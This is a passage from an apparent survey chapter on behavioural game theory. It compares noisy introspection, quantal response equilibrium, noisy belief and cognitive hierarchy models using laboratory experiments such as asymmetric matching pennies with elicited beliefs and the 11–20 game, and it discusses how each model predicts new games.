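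Participants bought far more information than the equilibrium predicts. To explain this, Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated a logit model with a separate error rate for each level of reasoning: the participant's own choices, the choices the participant attributes to others, the choices the participant thinks others attribute to third parties, and so on. They found that inferences became significantly noisier at higher levels and that participants used only short chains of reasoning. Noisy introspection assumes this pattern. However, some participants may simply have liked having their own information, which would appear in the model's estimates as distrust of others.

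A later experiment gave a less uniform result. *Fragility of information cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010) applied the same statistical model to a game with free information and two groups of participants. The less informed group received private signals that were right two thirds of the time. The better informed group received signals that were right four fifths of the time and also saw the less informed group's guesses. The table compares the error rates in the two studies.

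| Error rate | Kübler and Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, less informed | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to predecessors | higher than own | higher than own | lower than own |
| Thought to be attributed by predecessors to those before them | higher again | twice own | twice own |

The better informed participants thought that their predecessors made fewer errors than they did, which noisy introspection rules out. In equilibrium they should always have followed their own signal, but when it contradicted a cascade they did so only a third of the time, and 15 percent of the time after five or more identical guesses. Noise rose at the next level for both groups. The participants' stated beliefs support this, since they became more confident with each further guess in a cascade. But the increase in noise was modest. An error rate that doubles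 over two steps implies that noise grows by a factor of about 1.4 per step, while Goeree and Holt's estimate of 4.1 from matrix games implies a 17-fold increase over the same two steps.

### Noise in choosing or noise in believing

These estimates assume that all the noise in a player's own behavior comes from choosing. A player may instead choose perfectly but hold a belief that varies from one occasion to the next. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, models this as noisy belief equilibrium, in which each player draws a belief at random and best responds to it. The beliefs are unbiased, meaning that half are above the other player's true probability of choosing an action and half below, and they shift up when that probability rises.

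In the running example, Column plays Right whenever Column's belief in Top is above 50 percent. If Row plays Top more than half the time, more than half of Column's beliefs are above 50 percent, so Column plays Right more than half the time. Similarly, Row plays Top more than half the time whenever the true probability of Left is above 12.5 percent. Regular QRE imposes the same two conditions for a different reason. Both models therefore allow the same region, with Top above 50 percent and Left between 12.5 and 50 percent. Friedman proved that the regions are the same in every game of this matching pennies type, so choice frequencies from one such game cannot show where the noise is.

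Data from other games can distinguish noisy belief equilibrium from QRE. Multiplying all payoffs by ten changes no best response, so it has no effect in a noisy belief equilibrium, but it usually changes a QRE. Noisy belief equilibrium also allows only rationalizable choices, which in the traveler's dilemma means that everyone claims 180 cents. Noisy beliefs alone therefore cannot explain why subjects with the small penalty claimed 280 cents on average.

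A researcher who attributes mistakes to noisy choices when they come from noisy beliefs, or the reverse, may make bad predictions for new games. Friedman and Ward (2024), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, give a hypothetical example in which both players of a matching pennies game choose their better option 60 percent of the time. In a second game, each option pays a guaranteed amount equal to its average payoff in the first. QRE has to predict 60 percent again, because the expected payoffs are the same. But if players erred in the first game because they were unsure what the other would do, nearly everyone should now take the larger amount.

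Allowing noise in both beliefs and choices makes the model hard to refute with choice data alone. If Row favours Top, more than half of Column's beliefs favour Right, and Column follows each of those beliefs more than half the time, so the model guarantees only that Column plays Right more than a quarter of the time. In the running example, the combined model allows 53 percent of all combinations of choice frequencies, compared with 18.75 percent for either model alone.

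### Asking players what they expect

Friedman and Ward therefore asked subjects for their beliefs directly. They used six versions of the following matching pennies game, with X equal to 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| Bottom | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Each point gave a one percent chance of winning $10. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever the value of X, and Column plays Left with probability 20/(20 + X).

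The main treatment had 110 students from Columbia and Barnard, who each kept the same role throughout. In the first stage, they played each version of the game twice, mixed with other games. In the second stage, they played each version five more times. Each time, they first stated the probability that a randomly selected first-stage player in the other role had made a particular choice. They then made their own choice against one of those recorded choices. The payment for beliefs rewarded honest reports whatever a subject's attitude to risk. Subjects learned no results until the end, so they could not revise their beliefs in response to experience.

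The table compares first-stage choices with the median beliefs about them.

| X | Row plays Top | Column's median belief in Top | Column plays Left | Row's median belief in Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 40 | 42% | 69% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 51% | 33% | 66% | 65% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 74% | 70% |
| 1 | 31% | 10% | 74% | 74% |

Row players' median beliefs were always within eight percentage points of what Column players did. Column players' median beliefs were too extreme in every version. They expected Row players to go for the larger prize, but Row players' choices stayed much closer to an even split.

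Friedman and Ward used these data to test two axioms about choices, from regular QRE, and two about beliefs, from noisy belief equilibrium.

| Axiom | What it requires | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | players choose an option more often when they expect it to pay more | not rejected | not rejected |
| Monotonicity | for any given belief, players choose the better option more than half the time | rejected unless large prizes count for less | not rejected |
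| Belief-responsiveness | beliefs in an option rise when the other side plays it more often | not rejected | not rejected |
| Unbiasedness | the median belief equals the actual frequency | not rejected | rejected |

Subjects responded to changes in the right direction. When a Column player's stated belief moved by one percentage point, the probability of choosing the option it favoured rose by 0.4 to 1 point. The only significant exception to belief-responsiveness was between X = 40 and X = 10. Column players expected Row to play Top much more often when X = 40, but Row played it slightly less often.

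The axioms about levels did worse. When X is 80, Top is the better option for Row whenever the probability of Left is above 20 percent, but Row players favoured Top only when they put that probability above about 35 percent. At 30 percent, Top earns 24 points on average and Bottom earns 14, but Top leaves Row with nothing 70 percent of the time. In a 2020 draft, Friedman and Ward counted this as a failure of monotonicity. They no longer reject monotonicity in the 2024 version, because nearly all the violations in the six games disappear when they add a single curvature parameter, which makes each extra point worth less than the one before. Points were chances of winning a fixed prize, so ordinary risk aversion can't explain the curvature. Ochs's lottery tickets raised the same puzzle, since explaining those results with QRE also required assuming that subjects undervalued the large prize.

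Such an adjustment doesn't explain the bias for Column, whose payoffs are symmetric. Random misreporting doesn't explain it either. If true beliefs were unbiased and subjects were equally likely to report too high or too low a number, at most three quarters of the reports could lie on one side of the actual frequency. When X was 80, much more than three quarters of the reports were above the actual frequency.

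### Why the two roles differ

Column's median beliefs are close to X/(X + 20), which gives 80, 67, 33, 20, 9 and 5 percent for the six games. Luce's simplest rule, in which choice probabilities are proportional to payoffs, predicts the same percentages for a Row player who thinks Left and Right are equally likely. Column players seem to have imagined a noisy level-1 Row, or perhaps just compared Row's two prizes.

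Neither model describes both roles well. QRE describes Row's beliefs correctly but not Column's. Noisy introspection can account for how Column thinks about Row, but in the running example it has Column underestimate how often Row plays Top, expecting 82 percent when Row plays it 99.6 percent of the time. In Friedman and Ward's game with X = 80, Column overestimated it, expecting 80 percent when Row played Top only half the time. The same forecast would have been too low for Goeree and Holt's students in Virginia, 96 percent of whom chose Top. The direction of Column's bias therefore depends on how Row players behave, which differs considerably between experiments.

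The bias also reduced Column's earnings very little. When X was 80, Row played Top half the time, so Left and Right each earned Column 10 points on average. A Column player who expected 80 percent Top and always chose Right lost no points, and might have been slow to notice the mistake even with feedback.

Friedman and Ward suggest that the difference between roles comes from which payoffs stand out. Both players first notice Row's unusual prize. Column can respond to it immediately, but Row has to take another step and think about how Column will respond. Row players did take longer to state their beliefs in all six games.

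The same session included a few other games in which one player had an option that was always better, and the other could either respond to it or choose what would be best against a random opponent. Subjects who had been Row in the matching pennies games and those who had been Column both put the chance that an opponent would choose an always-better option at about 85 percent. But the Row subjects thought there was a 56 percent chance that an opponent would respond to their own always-better option, while the Column subjects put it at 33 percent. Since the experimenters assigned roles at random, this gap must come from what subjects did during the session. This is a problem for any model in which depth of reasoning is a fixed trait, and for noisy introspection with a single growth factor for everyone.

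### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

All of this assumes that people act on the beliefs they report. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker tested this in a 2008 study of 14 one-shot games with three options per player. On average, subjects failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with two thirds for someone choosing at random. Subjects also seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing an option. If so, their stated beliefs aren't the ones behind their choices, and a researcher who assumes they are will mistake the difference for noise in choosing.

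Pedro Rey-Biel found more consistency in a 2009 study of ten games, also with three options per player, where about 67 percent of choices were best responses to stated beliefs. In Friedman and Ward's two-option games, where a coin toss would achieve 50 percent, the rates were 85 percent for Column and 64 percent for Row. Row's rate fell from 74 percent when X was 80 to 54 percent when X was 1 or 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. These rates are calculated with Row's payoffs at face value, so some of the failures occurred because players undervalued larger prizes.

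QRE and noisy introspection both predict that players will sometimes fail to best respond when the loss in payoff is small, so such failures alone do not count against either theory. Failures unrelated to payoffs would count against both. Among Column players whose beliefs were at least 30 points away from indifference, a one-point change in belief moved the choice probability by 0.5 to 0.6 points, even though the best response stayed the same. A logit rule would produce this pattern, unlike trembles with a fixed probability.

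Each subject's stated beliefs also varied when the same game was repeated. Over the five times a subject saw a game, the gap between the highest and lowest stated belief averaged 25 percentage points for Row and 21 for Column. Removing any steady trend reduced these figures only to 21 and 18. Changes in a subject's stated belief predicted changes in that subject's choice, so the variation cannot be only careless reporting.

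This noise differs from the noise in noisy introspection, where everyone in the same role with the same parameters holds the same belief every time. A Column player who expects 90 percent Top on one occasion and 65 percent on another doesn't fit that model, even if the average is right.

Friedman and Ward estimated how much each kind of noise contributes by removing one at a time. To remove the noise in beliefs, they replaced a subject's five stated beliefs about a game with their median and predicted choices from a noisy response rule fitted to that subject. To remove the noise in choices, they kept the five beliefs and assumed that the subject always best responded to them. They compared both predictions with how often the subject chose each option.

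| Average prediction error, in percentage points | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Only choices are noisy | 11 | 13 |
| Only beliefs are noisy | 11 | 16 |
| Uniform random choice | 36 | 41 |

The difference for Column comes from four subjects who nearly always chose the worse option and had probably misunderstood the game. Without them, the errors are 10 points with noisy choices and 9 with noisy beliefs. Friedman and Ward conclude that the two kinds of noise are equally important, including in the latest version of the paper (2025). The comparison may understate the role of beliefs, because only the prediction with noisy choices uses a noise parameter fitted to the subject's own choices.

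The result depends on the method. In a 2019 draft, Friedman and Ward removed the noise in beliefs by replacing them with opponents' actual frequencies, which also removes any bias. By that measure, noisy choices mattered more for Row and noisy beliefs mattered more for Column. Under either method, a researcher who fits QRE to choices alone will probably mistake some of the noise in beliefs for noise in choices, and so overestimate µ.

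### Does asking for beliefs change play?

Asking subjects to state their beliefs may make them think harder about the other player. In Friedman and Ward's main treatment, Row's choices changed significantly from the first stage, which had no belief questions, to the second, which did. When X was 80, Row players chose Top 12 percentage points less often in the second stage. When X was 5, they chose it 19 points more often. Both changes were away from Row's larger prize, as we would expect if Row players had started to anticipate Column's response. Column's choices changed less, and the change was not significant at the 5 percent level.

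The second stage also came later and used recorded opponents, so Friedman and Ward had 54 other subjects go through both stages as a control, without stating beliefs. These subjects' choices did not differ significantly between the stages in either role, which suggests that the belief questions caused the difference in the main treatment. Elisabet Rutström and Nathaniel Wilcox had reported a similar result in 2009. They found that asking for beliefs in a game like the one with X = 1 affected only the player with asymmetric payoffs. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects in their 14 games.

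The evidence that Row's beliefs are accurate is weakened because Row players stated them in the second stage, when the questions had already changed how they played. Their expectations in the first stage may have been cruder. The evidence that Column overestimates Row's attraction to the larger prize is stronger, because the questions had little effect on Column's choices and Column's beliefs were about what Row players had done before the questions were asked.

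## Fitting on some games and predicting others

In much of the evidence so far, researchers judged a model on the same choices they had used to estimate its parameters. This favours flexible models, because an extra parameter can always fit some of the chance variation in the data. A harder test is to estimate the parameters on some games and then use them, unchanged, to predict what people do in others. A parameter that only fitted chance patterns in the first games won't improve these predictions, and a model that fits for the wrong reason will probably predict badly once the payoffs change.

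Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models across several data sets and found that a model had the same rank for fit as for prediction only 45 percent of the time. One model with eight parameters ranked fifth in fit and fourteenth in prediction.

### The 11–20 game

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the 11–20 game in 2012. Two players each request a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one point less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 points. The game suits the level-k model because 20 is the obvious request for someone who ignores the other player. If level-0 players request 20, level-1 players request 19, level-2 players request 18 and level-3 players request 17. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, 74 percent of subjects requested 17, 18 or 19.

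But these requests were also profitable. Because 6 percent of subjects requested 20, 12 percent requested 19 and 30 percent requested 18, a request of 19 earned 20.2 points on average, 18 earned 20.4 and 17 earned 23. A request of 20 always earned 20. QRE therefore also predicts that these requests will be popular, so this game alone cannot separate the two explanations.

Goeree, Louis and Zhang separated them by rearranging the ten amounts into a row of boxes, with the highest always on the far right. They paid the bonus to a player who chose the box immediately to the left of the other player's.

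| Version | Boxes, from left to right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderate | 14, 13, 12, 11, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 20 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Extreme | 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

If level 0 requests 20, each higher level chooses the next box to the left in every version, so the level-k model predicts the same distribution over boxes in all three. But the number of points a player gives up to try for the bonus varies a lot between versions. In Extreme, a level-1 player gives up nine points by requesting 11 instead of 20, which is worthwhile only if the other player requests 20 more than 45 percent of the time. Subjects did so 27 percent of the time. Requesting 19 gives up only one point, so a 5 percent chance of the bonus justifies it. Many subjects chose 19 in Extreme, although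 the level-k model counts this as nine steps of reasoning.

The experiment had 144 students in Zurich in sessions of 24. Half played the three versions above, and half played parallel versions with amounts from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 8. Each subject played each version three times: against one random opponent, then for the average payoff against all 23 others, and then for that average again after guessing how many of the 23 would choose each box. Nobody saw results until the end. Asking for beliefs did not significantly change what people chose, unlike in Friedman and Ward's matching pennies games.

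The parallel Extreme game is an exception to the rule that reordering leaves the level-k predictions unchanged. The box next to 10 contains 1 and pays only 9 even with the bonus. The best response to a request of 10 is therefore also 10, so it is a pure Nash equilibrium for both players to request 10, and level-k predicts a request of 10 at every level. Subjects requested 10 in 46 percent of cases, far more often than they requested 20 in the other Extreme game.

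### Predicting the other five games

Goeree and colleagues estimated every model from the 216 choices in the Baseline version of the 11–20 game. They used the same parameters to predict 1,080 choices in the other five games, 648 of them by people who had not played the Baseline version.

They estimated a version of noisy introspection in which players share one error parameter µ but take different numbers of steps. The numbers of steps follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with mean τ. The level-k models also use a Poisson distribution. The researchers added either trembles or logit errors to the level-k and Nash models. Trembles are equally likely however much they reduce the player's payoff. With either kind of error, players do not expect others to make these errors.

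The score for each model depends on L, the logarithm of the probability it gives to all the observed choices:

score = 100 × (L − L for random choice) / (L for the observed frequencies − L for random choice).

Uniform random choice therefore scores 0, and a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in each game scores 100. A model that predicts worse than uniform random choice scores below 0. In the table, a log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit to the Baseline game.

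| Model | Estimates | Log-likelihood, Baseline | Score for choices elsewhere | Score for beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy introspection | µ = 1.86, τ = 1.39 | −360.1 | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| QRE | µ = 3.10 | −386.3 | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| Nash, logit errors | µ = 2.30 | −431.9 | 62.7% | 44.3% |
| Nash, trembles | 23% random | −465.6 | 25.3% | 44.3% |
| Level-k, highest request at level 0, logit errors | µ = 7.14, τ = 1.60 | −373.6 | 60.1% | −5.0% |
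| Level-k, highest request at level 0, trembles | 36% random, τ = 1.85 | −386.8 | 16.9% | −5.7% |
| Level-k, random level 0, logit errors | µ = 1.30, τ = 0.97 | −372.7 | 48.5% | −0.9% |
| Level-k, random level 0, trembles | 33% random, τ = 1.61 | −396.2 | 39.4% | −2.0% |

A model's fit in the first game was a poor guide to how well it predicted the others. QRE and the second level-k model in the table fitted Baseline almost equally well, but in the other games QRE scored 79 percent and the level-k model scored 17 percent. Both level-k models with logit errors fitted Baseline better than QRE but predicted the other games less well.

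The most informative comparison is between noisy introspection and the level-k model with a random level 0 and logit errors. Both have two parameters, the same kinds of types and the same form of error, and they differ only in whether players expect others to err. Noisy introspection scores 81.3 percent for choices, and the level-k model scores 48.5 percent. The next table shows how expecting others to err affects the most common request at each level.

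| | Baseline | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, random level 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Level 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Level 3 | 17 | 11 |
| Noisy introspection, one step | 19 (34%) | 19 (34%) |
| Two steps | 18 (61%) | 19 (62%) |
| Three steps | 17 (95%) | 19 (57%) |

In Extreme, a level-2 player is certain that the other player will request 19. Nobody can undercut 19, because it is the leftmost box, so the level-2 player requests 20. A level-3 player is certain that the other will request 20, and so requests 11. Under noisy introspection, players who reason two or three steps expect requests to be spread out, with a fair chance of 18, so 19 remains the most attractive choice. The two models predict the same most common requests in Baseline, so that game could not distinguish between them.

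Part of the gap comes from a strict scoring rule that requires each subject to have the same type in every game. When Goeree and colleagues let types vary from game to game, the score rose to 69.3 percent for this level-k model and to 82.8 percent for noisy introspection.

Even the best model, noisy introspection, underpredicts requests for 20 in Extreme. At its estimated parameters, it predicts 19 about 38 percent of the time and 20 about 16 percent of the time, but subjects requested 20 in 27 percent of cases. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) offers a complementary explanation for the many choices of 19 and 20. In that study, which used communication within teams to reveal how people reason, players classified as level 0 did not simply request 20, and other players did not expect them to. The level-k predictions for Extreme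 depend heavily on what level 0 does, so the usual version may fail partly because of what it assumes about level 0.

### Why QRE does almost as well

QRE gives every player the same choice probabilities, but its score for choices does not differ significantly from that of noisy introspection. One reason is that QRE's probabilities are close to the averages over the types in noisy introspection. In Extreme, for example, the logit equilibrium with µ = 3.10 assigns a probability of about 37 percent to 19 and about 17 percent each to 18 and 20.

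The other reason is that a likelihood score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose one forecast gives a request a 60 percent chance and a second gives it 40 percent. Whenever the subject chooses something else, the first forecast had given that choice 2 percent and the second had given it 5 percent. Relative to the second, the first forecast gains 0.41 in log-likelihood when it is right and loses 0.92 when it is wrong, so it has to be right about 69 percent of the time to break even. QRE, with its larger µ, spreads its predictions widely and rarely gives a very low probability to the choice a subject makes.

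Repeated choices distinguish the models. Each subject made three choices in each game. Under QRE, these are independent draws from the same probabilities for everyone, whereas under noisy introspection the probabilities depend on how a person reasons. A two-step player in Baseline makes the same request all three times with a probability of 24 percent, compared with 1 percent for a player who chooses at random.

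| | QRE | Noisy introspection | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different choices | 45.2% | 37.4% | 25.5% |
| Two the same | 48.4% | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| Same choice all three times | 6.4% | 16.5% | 26.9% |

Noisy introspection comes significantly closer to the data, but it still predicts far too much switching. People differ from one another more consistently than the model allows, so some of what is counted as random error in both models must be stable differences between people. They may differ in how precisely they choose, for example, since this version uses the same µ for everyone.

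### Expecting a spread of choices

Subjects' guesses about the other players were spread out too. They assigned the other 23 participants to between three and seven boxes in 83 percent of the 432 reports, and put everyone in one box in only 3 percent. Goeree and colleagues take this as evidence that people expect others to make noisy choices. It could also mean that subjects expected others to reason accurately but to different depths, since that would spread the choices over several boxes.

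The negative belief scores of the level-k models mainly reflect this spread. A level-k player above level 1 is certain which box the other will choose, so the model gives zero probability to such a player filling in several boxes. It can account for a typical subject only as a player with uniform beliefs, and its score is lower because it estimates that only some players have such beliefs. With a random level 0, the estimated share of these players is 52 percent in the version with trembles and 75 percent in the version with logit errors. The logarithms of these shares, −0.65 and −0.29, are in nearly the same ratio as the two scores, −2.0 and −0.9. The scores therefore show that people's beliefs were not certain, but provide little evidence about whether those beliefs were centred on the wrong boxes.

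The Nash scores for beliefs make the Nash prediction look more accurate than it is, because Goeree and colleagues mixed that prediction with random guessing and chose the mixture that best fitted those same beliefs.

QRE and noisy introspection are again statistically tied, at 65.8 and 63.7 percent. But when types can vary between games, noisy introspection rises to 89.6 percent, while QRE, which has no types, stays at 65.8. This is the largest gap between the two models in the experiment. The gap depends on letting the same person reason further in one game than in another, which is plausible given how much subjects' apparent depth of reasoning varied within Friedman and Ward's sessions.

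### Letting precision differ between players

In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) gave each player their own precision λ. In their first model, heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows how precision is distributed in the population. Players don't know a particular opponent's precision, but they correctly predict the average behavior of all possible opponents.

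In their second model, truncated QRE, players underestimate others. A player with precision λ is unaware of anyone whose precision is above some limit θ(λ), which rises with λ. If f is the true density of precision in the population and F(x) is the share of people with precision below x, this player believes that the density is

f(λ′) / F(θ(λ)) for λ′ up to θ(λ), and zero above it.

The player has the right proportions among the people he or she can imagine, and more precise players have more accurate beliefs.

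Truncated QRE connects QRE to the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004. That model resembles level-k, but each player best responds to a mixture of all lower levels in their true proportions, instead of only to the level just below. This makes long chains of reasoning less likely to mislead players. In the asymmetric matching pennies game with the 320-cent prize, a level-3 Row in the level-k model is certain of Right and plays Bottom. In the cognitive hierarchy model, if players average one step of reasoning, a level-3 Row still expects Left 40 percent of the time, because most lower-level Column players choose evenly between Left and Right, and so plays Top. Every other Row above level 0 also plays Top, and the model predicts 82 percent Top and 63 percent Right overall.

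Rogers and colleagues derived the cognitive hierarchy model from truncated QRE by letting precision take only the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, with players aware only of others with lower precision. Players with zero precision choose at random, like level 0. As γ grows, everyone else's errors disappear, but their beliefs remain limited. Rogers and colleagues proved that, for almost all finite games, the choice probabilities converge to those of the cognitive hierarchy model. Intermediate values of γ give a model with both wrong beliefs and payoff-sensitive errors, much like noisy introspection.

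They tested the models on 17 matrix games that 74 students at Caltech and UCLA each played once. Twelve were rescaled versions of games that Stahl and Wilson had used to study levels of reasoning. The next table shows the published likelihoods converted to the scale used for the 11–20 game, where random choice scores 0 and a model that reproduces the observed frequencies scores 100.

| Model | Separate parameters for each game | Same parameters in all 17 games |
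|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 82% | 33% |
| QRE | 71% | 50% |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 72% | 53% |
| Truncated QRE | 86% | 60% |

These figures measure fit, because the estimates use data from all the games, but we can still learn about prediction by comparing the columns. The cognitive hierarchy model fits better than QRE when researchers can adjust its average depth of reasoning to each game, but it fits worst of the four models when they must use one value for all the games. Its players switch abruptly from one option to another as their beliefs change, so a value that works in one game can give badly wrong predictions in another.

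Heterogeneous and truncated QRE both have two parameters in this test, so the comparison is fair. Heterogeneous QRE, which lets precision vary but keeps beliefs correct, adds only three points to plain QRE's shared-parameter score, and the improvement is not significant in any single game. Truncated QRE, which lets players underestimate others' precision, adds ten points. Players' beliefs about others' precision therefore seem to matter more in these games than how much precision varies.

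Two of the games show why neither parent model is enough. In one, 63 percent of players chose an equilibrium option that the steps of the cognitive hierarchy never reach. QRE predicted 64 percent, while the cognitive hierarchy model's best prediction was uniform random choice, or a third for each option. The other was a matching pennies game in which the experimenters listed one of each player's two options twice. The logit rule gives each copy its own disturbance, which makes it more likely that one of the copies will look best. QRE therefore predicted that only 51 percent of Row players would choose the option listed once, but 78 percent did, close to the 73 percent that the cognitive hierarchy model predicted. Players apparently recognized the copies as the same option.

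The students also played a betting game for 25 rounds, with changing partners and different information about who would win. Truncated QRE fitted best here too. Players who knew that they would lose accepted the bet 5.5 percent of the time. Truncated QRE gave 4.8 percent, while plain QRE gave 12.9 percent because it took a lot of noise to fit the bets of players who were unsure of the outcome.

### Predicting games from ten studies

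Wright and Leyton-Brown tested noisy introspection on a much more varied set of games than the 11–20 experiment, whose games closely resemble one another. They first checked 1,805 citations of the papers that introduced noisy introspection and the other models, and found four studies that had compared noisy introspection with any of the others. All four compared only how well the models fit the data.

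Their own comparison pooled ten published data sets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They divided the games at random into ten parts, estimated each model on nine and predicted the tenth. They did this until every part had been predicted, then repeated the procedure with nine new divisions. They kept all the choices from a game in the same part, so no model was estimated on data from the game it was predicting. They expressed all payoffs in US cents to make precision comparable between studies.

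The best of the five initial models was quantal level-k, in which players at two levels make logit responses. In the pooled data, it made the choices in a typical test part about 10^109 times as probable as random choice did, compared with about 10^90 times for the cognitive hierarchy model. The ratios are this large because each part contains around 1,400 choices. Quantal level-k made the average choice about 20 percent more probable than random choice did, and the cognitive hierarchy model made it about 16 percent more probable.

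The comparison also included noisy introspection, in Goeree and Holt's version with only µ and t. It tended to do well on the same data sets as QRE. Both models beat level-k and the cognitive hierarchy on five of the data sets, but lost to them on several others and on the pooled data. On two others, noisy introspection beat level-k and the cognitive hierarchy while QRE lost to them. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that payoff-sensitive errors and limited steps of reasoning are separate features of behavior, and that a good model needs both.

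No model predicted best in every set of games. QRE predicted best in the 23 games that can be solved by two rounds of eliminating dominated options, which are options that do worse than another whatever the other player does. At least one other model also predicted better than quantal level-k in Goeree and Holt's ten games.

### What separate precisions add

In the pooled data, the estimated precisions in quantal level-k were 0.16 for level-1 players, 0.56 for level-2 players and 0.05 for level-1 players as level-2 players imagine them. The corresponding error parameters µ are about 6, 2 and 20 cents. Level-2 players therefore overestimate the noise in level-1 players' choices by a factor of about three, and treat it as about eleven times the noise in their own.

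This looks like direct support for noisy introspection, in which players' predictions of others are noisier than their own choices, but Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected another cause. They estimated that 32 percent of players chose at random. A level-2 player who knew this would expect others' choices to be noisy on average, even with a correct view of level 1. To check, they built versions of the model in which players respond to all lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. The next table compares versions that have levels 0 to 3 and use the same precision for every player's own choices. Each entry is the power of ten by which the model beats random choice in a test part.

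| Players respond to | Correct beliefs about others' precision | Beliefs may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The next level down | 107.1 | 113.5 |
| All lower levels | 110.4 | 113.1 |

Letting beliefs about precision be wrong improves prediction by a factor of 10^6.4 when players consider only the next level down, but by 10^2.7 when they consider all lower levels. More than half of the apparent underestimation therefore disappears once the model lets players know that some people choose at random. The rest may be real, but the versions with wrong beliefs need seven or eight parameters instead of four, and their accuracy varied more across divisions of the games.

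Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a simpler model, Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy. All players have the same precision and know that they do, their levels follow a Poisson distribution, and each player makes a logit response to the mixture of lower levels. The model reached 110.5 with two parameters, compared with 108.7 for the original quantal level-k model, which has five. They recommend starting values of 0.20 for precision, or a µ of 5 cents, and 1.12 for the average number of steps.

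Those values predict 84 percent Top and 65 percent Right in the running example, where Goeree and Holt observed 96 and 84 percent. The model assumes that a third of players choose at random. That share may be right on average over 142 games, but it is too high for this one, so a model that predicts best overall can still be a poor choice for a particular game.

### Later models

When Evans and Prokopenko tested their Quantal Hierarchy model on data they had set aside, they re-estimated its parameters for each game. Their results therefore measure how well the model predicts other people's choices in the same game, which is easier than predicting choices in a new game.

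*Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* (Xu, Cheng and Chen, 2023) replaces the Poisson distribution of levels with one estimated from each player's choices. In a laboratory lottery won by the person who picks the lowest number that nobody else picks, the new model's predicted frequencies were about half as far from the observed frequencies as the ordinary quantal cognitive hierarchy model's. But the comparison uses the same data as the estimation, and the more flexible distribution can fit chance patterns more closely, so it is not yet clear that the new model predicts new data better.

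### Where noisy introspection stands

Rogers and colleagues did not estimate noisy introspection. Wright and Leyton-Brown list it only in the form where everyone reasons alike, but they tested the form with types under another name. One of their variants has a random level 0, a single precision that everyone knows, Poisson-distributed levels, and players who respond by logit to the noisy play of the next level down. Apart from a limit of nine steps, this is the model that Goeree, Louis and Zhang estimated on the 11–20 game.

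It reached 106.9 in the pooled data, well ahead of the ordinary cognitive hierarchy, whose players above level 0 never err. This agrees with the 11–20 result that payoff-sensitive errors improve prediction. The quantal cognitive hierarchy, which has the same number of parameters and also lets players expect errors, scored higher, at 110.5. The only important difference is that its players think about everyone below them, including those who choose at random. Goeree, Louis and Zhang left cognitive hierarchy models out of their comparison because they expected them to perform much like the level-k and Nash models, so their experiment did not test the quantal cognitive hierarchy.

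The studies' results for QRE also differ. It nearly tied for first place in the 11–20 games but lost to level-k on the pooled data. This might be because players in the 11–20 games have ten options, several of which sacrifice little payoff, so there are many small mistakes for QRE to explain, whereas each player has only three options in 108 of Wright and Leyton-Brown's 142 games. The quantal cognitive hierarchy's lead over noisy introspection with types is also small in practical terms, since it makes the average choice only about 0.6 percent more probable.

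## How estimated error rates compare across games

The estimates of µ in the last few sections range from 0.3 cents to more than 7 points. µ depends not only on how careless people are but also on the units of the payoffs, the fitted model, the estimation method and the game. A group whose µ is more than twenty times another's is therefore not necessarily twenty times as careless. After allowing for these other factors, it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from differences between people.

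### Converting to a common scale

Bland and Turocy describe λ as having units of inverse utility. If we multiply every payoff in a game by ten and people choose exactly as before, the estimate of λ falls to a tenth and µ rises tenfold. Bland and Turocy also point out that λ does not appear in the equation that identifies the best-fitting equilibrium. Maximum likelihood finds the point on the curve of logit equilibria that is closest to the observed choices, and λ is the label of that point. Estimates of λ from two different games are comparable only if the payoffs are on the same scale.

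McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates of λ include 1.3 for O'Neill's game and 1.85 for the first rounds of Ochs's game. The lower λ would indicate noisier choices in O'Neill's game if the payoffs were on the same scale, but a player's best and worst outcomes are 9.1 cents apart in O'Neill's game and 1.1 cents apart in Ochs's. Multiplying λ by this range gives about 12 for O'Neill and 2 for Ochs, which suggests that Ochs's subjects were noisier relative to the stakes. If one option is better than another by a tenth of the payoff range, these estimates imply that players choose it 3.3 times as often as the other in O'Neill's game and 1.2 times as often in Ochs's.

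The next table does the same for other estimates from earlier sections. The last column is the payoff range divided by µ, so a higher number means less noise relative to what a player could win or lose.

| Data | Fitted model | µ | Payoff range | Range ÷ µ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | QRE | 0.77 (1982 cents) | 9.1 | 12 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | QRE | 4.0 (1982 cents) | 11.4 | 2.9 |
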